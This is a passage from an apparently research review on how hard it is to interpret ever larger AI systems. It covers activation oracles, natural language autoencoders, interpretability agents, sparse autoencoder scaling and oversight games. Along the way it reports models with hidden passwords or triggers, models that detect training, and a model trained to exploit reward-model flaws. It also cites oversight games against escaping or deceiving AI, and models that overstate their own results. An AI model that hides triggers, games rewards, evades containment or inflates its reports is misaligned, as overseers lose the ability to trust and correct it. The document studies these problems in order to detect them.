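Rosas and colleagues show that any model with a finite number of states can be reduced to the smallest possible size if such weights, called quasi-probabilities, are allowed. The resulting model gives the right probabilities for the agent's observations, but it can't be run step by step to show what happened in the simulated world, and it is much harder to interpret. For developers who want to know what an agent could learn, they recommend an epsilon-machine extended to include actions. This is the smallest model that an agent could keep up to date from its own experience, and it generally needs more states than one with quasi-probabilities. A third kind of model runs backwards from a bad outcome to its causes,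 but it can't be built for some environments, such as the deck with its shuffle.

The paper simplifies the world around an agent, but an interpreter could simplify a neural network in the same way, by merging internal states that lead to the same outputs whatever input comes next. The resulting model would be smaller than the network and lose no accuracy about its behaviour. The paper also gives a reason not to choose a model only by how much memory it needs, since the model that needs the least may be the one people understand worst.

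### Natural latents

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most details of one part of the world make no difference to distant parts, and that a small summary captures those that do. If this is right, many kinds of mind, including people and AI systems, should arrive at roughly the same summaries. Two interpreters should then rarely compress the same system so differently that they can't use each other's summaries.

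Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already have a short list of things it might mean. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain recognisable human concepts and that different networks develop similar internal patterns. They then prove when one mind's summary must be available to another. Take two parts of a system, X1 and X2. A summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

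- Mediation: for anyone who knows the summary, X1 gives no further information about X2.
- Redundancy: X1 alone is enough to work out the summary, and so is X2 alone.

Once a gas has settled to an even temperature, that temperature is very nearly a natural latent for two well-separated regions of the gas. Someone can measure it in either region, and once they know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give them almost no further information about those in the other.

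Suppose Alice uses the temperature and Bob uses some other summary that also satisfies mediation. Bob's summary must then contain everything the two regions have in common. This includes the temperature, since each region alone reveals it, so Bob's summary determines the temperature. A natural latent is therefore contained in every summary that explains how the parts are related, which makes it the smallest such summary. Conversely, Alice can be sure that her summary follows from Bob's only if it follows from each part alone, because Bob might use a complete description of X1, or one of X2, as his summary.

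The results hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

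Natural latents can be far smaller than the system they summarise. A record of 1,000 rolls of a die takes up to about 2,600 bits. If the die may be biased, the only information in the record that helps predict further rolls is an estimate of five probabilities. Each probability takes about half of log2 n bits, where n is the number of rolls, so the estimate takes about 25 bits. After a million rolls, the record takes up to 2.6 million bits and the estimate about 50. If much of an advanced network's behaviour depended on quantities like these probabilities, an interpreter's model would hardly have to grow as the network did.

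Nobody has shown that it does. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some systems have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X1 and X2 and agree on where X1 ends and X2 begins. Even if a translation is guaranteed to exist, they still have to work out which of Bob's concepts correspond to which of Alice's.

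Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, compares the models that two learners form when they learn slightly different behaviour, as they would from different data. Two ordinary hidden-state models may have no approximate translation between them, even if they model the same behaviour. But under certain conditions, a small enough difference in behaviour leads to only a small difference in structure for the smallest predictive models and for the smallest models that allow negative weights. Cifuentes regards this as support for the idea that networks converge on similar representations, provided they contain models of these kinds. Experiments have found signs of the predictive kind in language models' internal activity, but nobody has yet looked for the kind with negative weights.

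Even where natural latents exist, they leave out anything that can be learned from only one part of a system. Suppose the network in the earlier example stores its secret password in one small part, and the password can't be learned from the other parts. A summary of what the parts have in common would be small, and other interpreters could share it, but it would omit the password, which is the most dangerous fact about the network.

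### Rare errors and the choice of penalties

The strength of the case that a coarse model can stay small as the system grows depends on the distortion measure, which lists the penalties for confusing one thing with another. Marzen and DeDeo draw the penalties at random, while Rosas and colleagues let the agent's inputs and outputs determine which differences matter. An interpreter of an advanced AI has to decide which confusions are harmless, perhaps before knowing what the system can do.

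Avoiding a few grave errors doesn't necessarily require a larger summary. Suppose ten inputs in a million are dangerous, and the right response to each is to shut the system down. A monitor then needs only two categories, and each verdict carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information on average. If the ten inputs have no pattern, the monitor needs a list of them. The list takes only about 180 bits, but finding the inputs could take a million tests.

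An interpreter needs high fidelity when even the least harmful mistake loses more than the average loss it can accept. Suppose a system can develop a million equally likely faults, each fault needs its own remedy, and a wrong remedy loses at least one point. To keep the average loss to 0.5 points, the interpreter needs at least 9 bits of information about the fault. Keeping it to 0.01 points takes at least 19.6 bits, close to the 19.9 needed to identify the fault exactly. Higher stakes have the same effect as a lower acceptable loss. If a wrong remedy loses at least 50 points and the acceptable average stays at 0.5, the interpreter again needs at least 19.6 bits.

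Averages can also hide rare disasters. If a state occurs once in a billion observations and missing it adds 1,000 points of loss, it raises the average loss by only a millionth of a point. A summary designed to keep the average loss at 0.01 can ignore it. If missing it adds a billion points, the average rises by a whole point and the summary has to include it. Whether the model includes the event therefore depends on the interpreter's estimate of how bad it would be.

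Protecting against the worst case takes more computation. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for how coarse a learning agent's model should be. The agent starts with a coarse model and refines it once the error from incomplete learning is as small as the error from coarseness. The rule rests on a guarantee:

error in estimated value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

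where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The abstraction error in this formula is a worst case over all states. But worst-case distances of this kind are often very expensive to calculate, so Rosas builds the coarse models by minimising an average instead. In tests on small standard problems, agents with heavily compressed models performed almost as well as possible. An average bounds the worst case only under further conditions, however. If a state occurs once in a million steps, the error there can be up to a million times the average.

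Some serious facts about a system may still be short to state, such as the one in Jenner's example, that a network checks whether it is in training. Once somebody has found a fact like that, a coarse model can include it with very little added detail. Whether anyone looks for it depends on the penalties they assumed. In the monitor example, where one output in a hundred was harmful, examining nothing was reasonable when both kinds of mistake counted equally and each bit carried a high penalty. If missing a harmful output was really 99 times worse than a false alarm, that choice would have been wrong even though the formula was applied correctly.

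## The case that machines can do the interpreting

Most of the limits described so far apply because the interpreter's capacity stays fixed while the system grows. A person would need seven years to read the small network's weights, but an ordinary computer can load all 3.5 gigabytes of them in seconds. If AI does the interpreting, its memory and speed can grow with the systems it studies, because the same advances in chips and training improve both.

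Using a machine as the interpreter eases the limit on explanation length more than the limit on search. A machine can store an explanation of a billion bits, so the theorems about length matter mainly for the explanations it passes on to people. Its speed helps much less with an exhaustive search, because every ten extra components multiply the work by about a thousand. A machine interpreter therefore has to find explanations by skill, as human researchers do.

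### Labels for single components

In 2023 OpenAI researchers automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss this approach, which works as follows:

1. Collect the passages of text on which a neuron is most active.
2. Have a language model write a short label for what they have in common.
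3. Give a language model the label and some new text, and have it predict how active the neuron will be at each word.
4. Score the label by how well the predictions match the neuron's real activity.

Other researchers later applied the method to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Its weakness, which the OpenAI researchers pointed out, is that a label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to snow but is labeled "winter", the label will do well on Canadian news and fail on Australian news.

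### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, looking at the result and choosing again. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already analysed. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, wrote its own test sentences and copied activity from one input to another to see what changed. It used its tools about 14 times per component.

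The agent's explanations often matched the published ones. But the same language model did about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results and made to answer in one pass, so designing its own experiments brought no consistent gain. Haklay and colleagues also came to doubt that matching published explanations was a sound test. One published analysis described a component as attending to the previous word, but the agent could not confirm this. When the researchers checked 150 other passages, the component attended most strongly to the previous word in only 42% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues.

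In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 small networks built from short programs. This reduced the risk of memorisation and meant that the job of each of the networks' 163 components was known in advance. The agent observes a component, proposes what it does, tests the idea by interfering with the component, and starts again if the test refutes it. Two language models graded the descriptions of the components and the overall task, and the lower grade counted. The table gives the results for agents built on four language models.

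| Language model | Correct type of component | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There were only five types of component, and an agent that always named the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions were a harder test, and even the best agents earned less than 60% of the available marks. The three stronger language models usually started from sensible hypotheses but failed more often at testing them, because the test plan was incomplete, the code crashed or the agent never reached a conclusion. In a case study on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained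 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for adding three numbers.

In both studies, the agents received a circuit that somebody had already found, so they did not have to search for it. Complexity theory shows that this search can be hard.

### Questions about internal activity

A language model can also learn to read another network's activity directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four language models as such readers, or "oracles". They recorded a system's activity while it read a text, added it to the oracle's own activity at marked places in a prompt, and asked the oracle a question in plain English. The oracle learned from about a million examples, which included questions about the instructions the system was following, yes-or-no questions about the text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after the recorded activity. Training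 an oracle for a network with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one high-end chip.

The researchers tested the oracles on systems that others had trained to keep secrets. One group of systems gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. On systems that followed concealed instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that didn't look inside the network did better than the oracle.

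The oracles often guess wrong, and they don't express doubt because nobody trained them to. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also cites evidence that a language model's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct, even though a simple program can predict this from the model's internal activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. This is a serious fault in a safety tool, because a user may take the oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that it is absent.

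### Descriptions that a second network turns back into activity

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this:

1. Record the system's activity at one point in a text, as a list of numbers.
2. Have a copy of the system, called the verbalizer, describe the list in a few short paragraphs of English.
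3. Have a second copy, called the reconstructor, rebuild the list from the English alone.
4. Reward the verbalizer when the rebuilt list is close to the original, and train the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

A sparse autoencoder also compresses activity into a short message, but this method uses English instead of a specially built dictionary. The two networks might develop a private code, so the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries and penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

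To test whether the descriptions are useful, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained in an earlier study to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An agent then had to discover the motive behind dozens of the resulting odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% without it, in both cases without seeing the training data. But when the agent could search the early training texts, which included documents describing the flaws, it did well without the method, and adding the method brought no benefit.

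A trained pair also doesn't have to be replaced every time a developer adjusts the system. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a pair made for the original network loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of it.

The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean history, for example, the verbalizer may name a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points in the text. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about what the system was planning.

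Šekrst and Geld object to the reward itself, because a description can contain enough information to reconstruct the activity well and still be wrong about what the activity does. Results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) support this objection. Across twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, scores on every test of usefulness improved early on, but some then got worse while the reconstructions kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the system's answer to a mathematics problem. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying that reward throughout training made them vague.

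It is also unclear how much these methods add to reading what a system writes. Bazzani and Mossing cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the system's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also cites later work by Karvonen and colleagues as finding that activation oracles give interpretability agents no clear gains.

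### What a person can check

A machine interpreter can produce more text than a person can practically read. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each point in a text, so describing every point in a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 3.75 million words, which would take a person 11 days of nonstop reading. A 500-word report on the same transcript would be 7,500 times shorter, but it would leave out nearly all of that detail.

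The reader doesn't have to repeat the search behind the report, though, because some explanations are much easier to check than to find. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's description of its activity at the line break suggested that it already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". A person with access to the tools can test this as follows:

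1. Edit the description so that the rabbit becomes a mouse, and change related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Run both versions of the description through the reconstructor and subtract one list of numbers from the other.
3. Add the difference to the system's activity at the line break and let it finish the poem.
4. Read the last word.

With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled. Still, the person running the test doesn't need to know how any of the three networks works. If the edit had made no difference, they would have had reason to doubt the explanation.

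This test has a weakness, because adding "mouse" to the activity might make the system write about mice whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by adding the answer to the activity. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activity affects the choice, but point out that it could be a record of the instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

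People can check some machine interpretations without special tools. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the system were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. A person who is shown such an example can spot the mismatch in a few seconds, but finding it among all the training data without a hint could take months.

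Easy checking also makes an unreliable interpreter more useful. If an agent finds a hidden motive in 12% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 18 attempts have a 90% chance of including at least one success. The extra attempts help only if somebody can tell which reports are right. This approach does not help with a claim that something is absent. A person can type in a particular password to confirm that it makes a network misbehave, but no single test can confirm that no such password exists.

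### Overseers weaker than the system

The evidence on whether weaker overseers can keep up with stronger systems is mixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games in eleven. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer:

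| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the culprit in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a flaw deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

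These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding stages narrows the gap in ability at each step, but every stage has to succeed. If each of ten stages works 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra stages tend to help when the overseer has the advantage against an equally able opponent, and that otherwise a single stage is best.

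The games were simplified, and the opponents were only role-playing. The overseers also judged from conversations and code, not from the system's internal activity. An interpreter who can read that activity has an advantage that these estimates leave out, though the results on oracles and verbalizers suggest the advantage is still modest.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026), a later study, found less of a link between ability and success. It tested nine language models as monitors on a task where the best possible score was known. They fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of it, and the study detected no advantage for the more capable models, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. Giving seven of them a procedure to follow cut the average shortfall from 41 points to 16. When told exactly what to compare, they were almost always right. For this task, at least, much of the problem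 was that the monitors didn't know what to look for. A person can sometimes supply that knowledge, even to a machine that is better at everything else.

People may still run short of time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) compares the amount of oversight that AI research needs with the amount it gets. Automating the research can increase both, by providing better monitoring tools and creating more to oversee. A company may also leave its tools unused because they take money and time.

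### Concepts that people lack

Having machines search for explanations does not help people understand a system if the explanations use ideas people can't grasp. People already share some of a network's concepts and could learn others with effort or a good translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest, which people could never understand, alien concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence's implicit explanations fall within a certain class of complexity. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". They regard at least the weak form as necessary for interpretability to succeed, but they don't argue that either form is true, and they leave the class of complexity for others to define.

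Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. One conjecture, by analogy, is that any mind that can explain things at all may be able to understand any other mind of the same class, given enough time and the right tools. The conjecture's weak point is the time it allows. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out every step of a network with 7 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter and one operation per second, producing a single token would take about 440 years, and the person might finish with no idea why the network chose it. So the conjecture has to mean that short explanations exist in terms people can learn, which is a much stronger claim than that people can follow the steps.

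The verbalizer experiments give the weak form some support. Much of the variation in a language model's activity can be reconstructed from a few paragraphs of English, even after the paragraphs are translated into French. This would be surprising if most of that activity consisted of alien concepts. But 20% to 40% of the variation is lost, and nobody knows how much of that is unimportant detail, imperfect training, or something English can't express. The share of variation is also a poor guide to importance, since a secret password can matter a lot but occur so rarely that it contributes almost nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a system with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even when other methods can detect it.

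The systems in these experiments were also trained largely on human writing, which makes them more likely to use human concepts. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments might use fewer of these concepts. People might then have to learn new ideas from the machine, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a later paper by Ayonrinde on how to teach such ideas.

### Whether the interpreter needs an interpreter

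Cheng objects that somebody would have to explain the machine interpreter too. The rabbit test is a counterexample, because the test's result doesn't depend on how the verbalizer arrived at its description. The objection is stronger when people can't test the machine's claim, such as a report that a system has no dangerous plans, because believing the report then requires trusting the machine that wrote it.

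The verbalizer begins as a copy of the system it describes, so it might share the system's faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may be honest even when the system isn't, because its training rewards a complete account of the activity. They also acknowledge that it could infer things the activity doesn't contain and report them as part of it.

Two reports from Epoch AI, a research group, also give direct evidence that language models are unreliable judges of research, including their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reported that language models overstated their results when they wrote up their attempts to invent a new training method. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with the same habits would exaggerate how well its explanation had survived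 testing, and another copy of the agent might approve the explanation when asked to review it.

Many of the experiments described here use language models as graders, so these habits could also inflate their results. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by counting the lower of two grades. They also compared the grades with those of human judges on ten of the tasks and found substantial agreement.

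People can measure how reliable a machine interpreter is without understanding it, much as a hospital can check a laboratory by sending it samples whose contents are known. Researchers do this by testing interpreters on systems with planted secrets, which is how they know that an oracle finds the hidden word about one time in five. Karvonen and colleagues caution that such systems differ from ordinary ones in only a few simple ways, whereas normal training changes a network's behaviour in many ways at once. An interpreter's score on planted secrets may therefore be a poor guide to how often it would find a dangerous tendency that nobody planted.

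## What explanations of language models have cost so far

Whether an interpreter's model has to keep growing with the system is partly a matter for measurement. Since 2024 researchers have built dictionaries of features for large language models, traced circuits inside them, and trained networks that are easier to understand in the first place. Only some of this work has reached systems that companies sell:

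| What researchers measured | Largest system |
|---|---|
| How a feature dictionary's error falls as it grows | GPT-4 |
| Circuits behind answers to single prompts | production language models |
| Circuits found by regression | 9 billion parameters |
| Networks with nearly all weights set to zero | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Networks with only a few neurons active at a time | 5 layers, trained on children's stories |
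| Proofs of accuracy based on explanations | 1 layer, toy task |

The GPT-4 measurements date from 2024, and much stronger systems have appeared since.

### Dictionary size, sparsity and error

An interpreter who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses n, the number of features in its dictionary, and k, the number that may be active at once. Whatever part of the activity those k features can't rebuild is the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of many sizes on the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 and fitted this formula:

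error = e^(−0.50) × k^0.26 × n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

An error of 100% is no better than always guessing the average activity. The formula gives the following values, with the last two rows going beyond the dictionaries they trained:

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
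| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| no limit | 20% | 18% |

Allowing more active features lowers the error but lengthens every description. In a dictionary of 16 million features, identifying one takes 24 bits and recording its strength takes perhaps 8, so going from 32 to 128 active features lengthens each token's description from about 1,000 bits to 4,100.

Increasing the number of dictionary entries, n, shrinks the formula's first term only slowly. With 32 active features, halving that term takes about 70 times as many entries. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training rose roughly as n^0.65, and the work per token rises in proportion to n, so total computation rises roughly as n^1.65. If these trends continued, halving the first term would take over a thousand times as much computation.

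The second term doesn't shrink as n grows. Gao and colleagues had not been sure such a floor would exist, and they suggest that some of the activity may be noise or have structure that a list of features doesn't capture.

In a comparison of networks of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design, larger networks needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error with 32 active features, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is direct evidence that this kind of explanation needs a larger dictionary for a larger system, though it comes from one family of networks and one layer in each.

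The slow improvement is not limited to large networks. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search software uses to compare documents, and found that the error fell in proportion to n raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. The GPT-4 formula gives nearly the same powers for 16 to 64 active features, but its powers apply only to the part of the error above the floor.

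### The largest dictionaries of 2024

OpenAI's largest dictionary had 16 million features. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a network trained with 10% of its computation. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero. Setting it to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so an interpreter who saw only the 98.2% might think the explanation was nearly complete.

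In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic built dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. Many features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. A training method that OpenAI published a few weeks later left only 7% of the features dead in a dictionary of 16 million, so that dictionary had more working features than Anthropic's largest.

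Anthropic described the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet as a small subset of what the model had learned. It estimated that the computation needed to find all the features with its May 2024 methods would "vastly exceed" the computation used to train the model, but gave no number. Avoiding dead features reduces the computation needed, but a dictionary without any would still improve only at the slow rate OpenAI measured. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of 2026 don't use a fixed dictionary, but they also leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

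Rare features require the largest dictionaries to find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, note that Anthropic's dictionaries picked up concepts roughly in order of how often they occur. In ordinary text, a concept's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so finding one that is ten times rarer takes a dictionary about ten times larger. Finding something like a secret password could therefore require an enormous dictionary.

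Someone also has to find out what each feature means. A person who spent one minute on each of 16 million features would need about 90 years of eight-hour days. Language models can write the labels, but Gao and colleagues warn that a label can be too broad and still score well. In their example, from OpenAI's 2023 labelling research, a feature activated on "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scored highly. They think this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Detecting overly broad labels requires testing each label on text where the feature should not activate, which they describe as extremely expensive.

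### Dark matter

Researchers call the network activity that a dictionary fails to explain its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear formula applied to the network's original activity predicts more than 90% of this error's size and about half of the error itself. An interpreter can therefore tell fairly well at which words the explanation will be poor, without knowing what is missing from it.

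Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suspect that the half of the error the linear formula can't predict differs in kind from the rest. Choosing the active features more carefully reduced it only slightly. Adding information from dictionaries for earlier layers helped more, which suggests that some of what looks unexplained at one layer is easier to describe at another.

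Dark matter could consist of many rare features, or of structures that the dictionary describes badly. Michaud and colleagues studied an example of the second possibility, features that vary along a curve. A network might, for example, represent the time of day as a position on a circle. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few entries, but more entries cover it more finely and slightly reduce the error. Training may therefore keep assigning entries to the circle instead of to features it has not yet found.

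To see when this happens, suppose that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving it m entries reduces its error to m^(−β). The best dictionary puts each new entry where it removes the most error, and the number of entries for the i-th feature is then proportional to

i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is less than α, the common features take up most of the entries however large the dictionary is, and the number of features found grows only as

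n^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only 40 times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether this happens in language models, because neither α nor β is known for them. The calculation also assumes that features don't overlap, which is false in practice. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle, the error kept falling until there were dozens of entries. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be strong or weak, extra entries soon stopped helping. If real features vary in this way, curvature may do little harm.

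### When more detail gives worse features

As a dictionary grows, its features split into narrower ones. Anthropic's million-entry dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The 34-million-entry dictionary has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. Which is more useful depends on the question. An interpreter using the larger dictionary would need to collect many narrow features to tell whether a system is discussing tourism.

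A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a network represents the word "short" as the sum of two patterns, one for words that begin with S and one for this particular word. An accurate description would list two active features. But training rewards short lists, so the dictionary can merge both patterns into the entry for "short" and leave the general feature inactive, which removes an item from the list without making the reconstruction worse. The general feature still looks like a detector for words that begin with S, but it misses "short". A safety team could have the same problem with a deception feature that doesn't activate on a kind of deception that has its own entry.

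The number of features a dictionary may use at once also matters. If a passage involves rain, thunder and Paris but the dictionary may use only two features, training will tend to merge rain and thunder because they usually occur together. The merged feature does not correspond to any single unit in the network's computation. Gao and colleagues note that using the same number of features for every token is probably a mistake, since some tokens involve more concepts than others.

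Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell how often dictionaries get features wrong. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore built a small language model whose true features are known. Each of its five layers has a block of 8,192 neurons, only 8 of which are active on any token, so the block's output is a sum of 8 patterns from a known list of 8,192. This is exactly the structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to find.

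A sparse autoencoder trained on one block's output, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features, reconstructed that output with an error of only 3.8%. Yet the average similarity between a true pattern and the closest dictionary entry was 0.465, where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. With 4 active features instead of 8, the similarity fell to 0.378. A dictionary can therefore rebuild nearly all of the activity from patterns that mostly differ from the ones the network uses.

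A transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input, did better, with an error of 1% and an average similarity to the true patterns of 0.709. Korznikov and colleagues think it did better because it has to imitate what the block does rather than just rebuild its output. Transcoders also did better with other numbers of active features and ways of enforcing sparsity, but all of these tests used the same small network.

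Minimum description length gives an interpreter a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. In the earlier example, a million patterns took up about 66 billion bits and each token had 50 active features. Doubling the dictionary adds another 66 billion bits and makes each feature's name one bit longer, which adds 50 bits per token. Suppose the better reconstruction saves 150 bits per token in corrections, so the net saving is 100. The larger dictionary is then worthwhile only if the interpreter wants to describe more than about 660 million tokens. *Interpretability as Compression* used this reasoning to choose among dictionaries for handwritten digits by their total description length. But description length alone doesn't prevent absorption, because merging the patterns for "short" also saves bits.

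### Running times for circuits

A dictionary lists what a network represents, but it takes a circuit to show how one feature leads to another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to find circuits. One method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections between them to explain a behaviour. Another, which draws attribution graphs, has produced clearer circuits for production language models, but it needs a separate analysis for each prompt and doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier words the network attends to.

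Most methods find circuits by interfering with components and measuring the effect on the output, which requires running the network many times. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that runs the network once on each input and records the activity. It then uses regression to predict each component's activity from the components before it, with a penalty that removes weak connections.

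The first test of CircuitLasso used 17 circuit-finding tasks for small networks, 16 of them artificial. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per circuit in 16 seconds. The most accurate standard method in the comparison averaged 2.98 errors in 49 seconds. About four-fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections.

They then applied the regression to feature dictionaries for larger language models. The task was to predict people's professions from their biographies, using training data in which profession was confounded with gender. The interpreter had to find the gender features so that the predictor could ignore them. The table compares CircuitLasso with SHIFT, a method based on interference.

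| Language model | Time for SHIFT | Time for CircuitLasso | Features CircuitLasso selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 258 s | 37 s | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 371 s | 47 s | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 908 s | 107 s | 59 |

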